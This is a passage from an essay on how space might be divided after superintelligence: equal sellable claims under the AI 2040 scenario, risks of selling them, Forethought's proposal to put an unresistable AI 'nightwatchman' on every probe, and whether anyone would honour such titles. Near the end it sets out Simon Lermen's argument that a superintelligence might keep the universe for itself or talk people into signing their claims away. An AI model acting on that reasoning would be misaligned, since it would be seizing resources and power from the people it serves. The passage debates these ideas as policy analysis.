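Even so, *Space governance* by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays can require an infeasible amount of cooperation, because companies want to profit from a growing industry and states fear that an adversary will dominate space. The organisation sees more promise in deciding beforehand how to allocate property and resolve disputes. A delay also does little good if it ends on a fixed date with nothing decided, because the race then starts on that date. In the Oklahoma land rush, thousands of settlers waited at the boundary for the signal to enter, and some slipped in early and hid.

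### A galaxy each

A much more ambitious division accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China slow down AI together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. People then divide up space with the help of AI systems they have good reason to trust. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports that the team moved the division of space into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

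Under the plan, everyone gets an equal claim to roughly one ten-billionth of the reachable universe and may sell it. In a comment on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026), Denkenberger estimates very roughly that each person would receive an Earth-sized piece of a swarm of collectors around the Sun, one star in the Milky Way and one galaxy. Since the star would typically take thousands of years to reach, Denkenberger suggests letting people sell the three separately. Someone who wanted a comfortable life near home could then sell their galaxy to someone who cared more about the distant future, and both would be better off.

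In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader didn't want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and that after a long history of religious wars, agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other deals. The second reader also expected dogmas to change within a few centuries. A third doubted this, because believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. If that is possible, toleration in space would be riskier than it has been on Earth, although a fight over who gets to shape the future might still be worse.

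### Selling the future

The sharpest disagreement is over whether people may sell their claims. If they may, those who are already rich can buy most of the claims. The epilogue argues that this is tolerable because even the poorest person would be rich by present standards.

If half of the world's eight billion people would sell their claims for $1,000 each, investors could buy half of the reachable universe for $4 trillion, or less than 1 per cent of the world's assets. One reader of the announcement thinks there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, but that seems too optimistic. In Russia in the 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few owners ended up in control. A galaxy that nobody will reach for millions of years is probably even easier to undervalue than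 a share in a factory.

Sales would matter less if fortunes still rose and fell afterwards, but *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out why they might not. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, all fortunes grow at the same rate. Someone a thousand times richer than a neighbour would still be a thousand times richer after both fortunes had grown a millionfold.

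The inequality might also affect how long people live. A tenth mansion adds little to anyone's life, but if more energy can extend life, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. People who expect the distribution of wealth to become fixed on a certain date also have a reason to take what they can before then, and to resist any safety measure that delays their gains. Larsen and colleagues recognise this danger when bargaining power decides who gets what, but letting people sell their claims would bring some of it back.

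One remedy is to ban sales, as most countries do with human organs. The ban would also have to cover thousand-year leases and loans secured on a claim, since these can amount to a sale. It would prevent some trades that help both sides, although owners could still use their share or live on what it produced. A milder rule, discussed in the supplement, would make people wait before selling.

The supplement also considers releasing claims in stages, with a tenth of all resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. Anyone who sold foolishly in the first round would lose only a tenth of their share, and people could correct the rules between rounds. But somebody would have to keep the other nine tenths unclaimed for a hundred years while the owners of the first tenth grew stronger. Giving equal shares in later rounds to everyone then alive would also reward people or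 machines for copying themselves.

Guthmann would go much further and take long-term control of capital away from everyone just before superintelligence arrives. The state would hold it at first, then hand it to a superintelligence with instructions to share equally. Guthmann thinks that a system only 1 per cent as efficient as capitalism would by then give everybody a good life, which weakens the usual economic case for unequal wealth, that it encourages production. A commenter calls the plan "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler", and Guthmann concedes having used the word "socialism" loosely. The plan prevents any owner from becoming dominant by giving the distributor that power from the start. Guthmann would still much prefer equal, sellable claims to a world in which 10,000 people control 90 per cent of everything, but doubts that people alive now should get the whole universe.

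### An enforcer on every probe

Enforcing any of these divisions gets harder with distance. If someone conquers another owner's galaxy, the neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years, and they may then prefer to strengthen their own defences. A trading partner in the Andromeda galaxy could likewise cheat for two million years before anyone on Earth found out.

The supplement to *AI 2040* mentions a possible solution in passing, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops it. No probe could leave the solar system without a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on board. The name comes from Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. On arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the new colony, which might require monitoring its industry and any new superintelligence built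 there. Further probes could leave only if they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing.

The nightwatchman would stop colonists from taking other people's property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroying the universe, if that is physically possible. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between star systems, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. A legitimate vote could change its rules. Forethought argues that prevention is necessary because, with billions of galaxies, some colonies are bound to do whichever of these things are physically possible, even if each colony is very unlikely to. A nightwatchman would have to travel with the first probes that could win a race, since one sent later might never catch up.

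The proposal still involves dominance, because it puts a nightwatchman that nobody can resist in every colony. The nightwatchman needn't own much, but it must be able to call on enough energy and weapons to defeat everyone else there together. Defenders of the proposal can say that a first mover would use such an advantage for its own ends, while the nightwatchman would act only to enforce a short list of prohibitions.

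That difference matters to Pettit because he objects to arbitrary power. A machine that provably could not act outside its list would be more like a lock than like Sparrow's kind owner. But the proof would cover only the list as written. If the colonists voted for a change and the nightwatchman rejected the vote, they couldn't force it to comply. As the universe expands, distant colonies will also stop receiving messages from the centre, so even a legitimate change decided there would never reach them.

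Whoever wrote the list would therefore hold much of the power, and would have used it before most of the people bound by the list were born. The nightwatchman would also protect whatever distribution of property it started with. If a first mover had already claimed the solar system and the probes, it would protect that claim just as it would protect an equal division. People would still have to agree on a fair division before the nightwatchman could enforce it.

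Forethought itself has serious reservations. The plan would lock in a code of law indefinitely, which no government in history has had the power to do. A code that was too broad could block moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue colonies get round it.

Identical nightwatchmen would also share their faults. Giving them different designs makes it less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With 100 designs, that is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 per cent, and a single rogue colony might destroy the rest.

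The surveillance would be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site in each star system, and some people would find it incompatible with freedom or privacy. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but nothing would then prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy. Forethought doesn't think anyone should trust a present-day government with such power, and would probably oppose the plan unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

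A comment on the EA Forum copy of the proposal suggests a long trial inside the solar system first. Everyone's resources would grow tenfold, and people would see what went wrong before taking the next step. The world now uses roughly 2,500 watts per person, so it would take about thirteen tenfold steps to reach an equal share of the Sun's output. By then people would know much more about what an enforcer had to prevent, and they could still correct a bad rule without waiting millions of years to learn its effects.

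### Whether anyone would honour the titles

Every scheme that gives people claims to unowned resources assumes that somebody will respect those claims. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks this assumption shows a lack of imagination. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only because some power enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence would be far stronger than humans, and it would have to choose between keeping the universe for itself and giving it to people who might one day replace the superintelligence.

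Lermen doesn't expect competition between machines to help. Machines might respect each other's property to avoid wars, as states sometimes do, but humans would not be parties to that agreement, just as dogs are not parties to human contracts. Even a machine that formally respected human property titles could probably talk people into signing them away. And a machine that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

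Alexander replies in the comments that nobody will own anything if AI is misaligned, but that misalignment isn't certain. Developers now train their systems to follow a written specification, which requires them to serve users and obey the law. If that method still works for superintelligence, today's institutions could develop gradually into those of the future, and money and property might survive. Lermen answers that developers wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that learning to follow one in training is very different from wanting to follow it when takeover is possible.

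*Dos Capital* points out that forecasts that today's investors will own galaxies also assume that others will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. That respect may not last long enough, even if humans stay in charge. If a few investors bought most of the universe for less than 1 per cent of the world's assets, a government a thousand years later could declare the sales unfair and cancel them.

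Lermen's argument about arbitrary wealth has less force against an equal division. A machine that cared about humanity could have good reasons to uphold equal claims, even if it ignored who owned shares in an AI company. The argument about power is harder to answer, but it also applies to a machine that takes an asteroid first, because its claim depends on its own strength or on others' willingness to respect it. Which claims hold will probably be settled near the Sun, long before anyone reaches another galaxy. An agreement about the Sun's light, made while the parties can still punish each other for breaking it, would therefore be worth more than deeds to distant galaxies.
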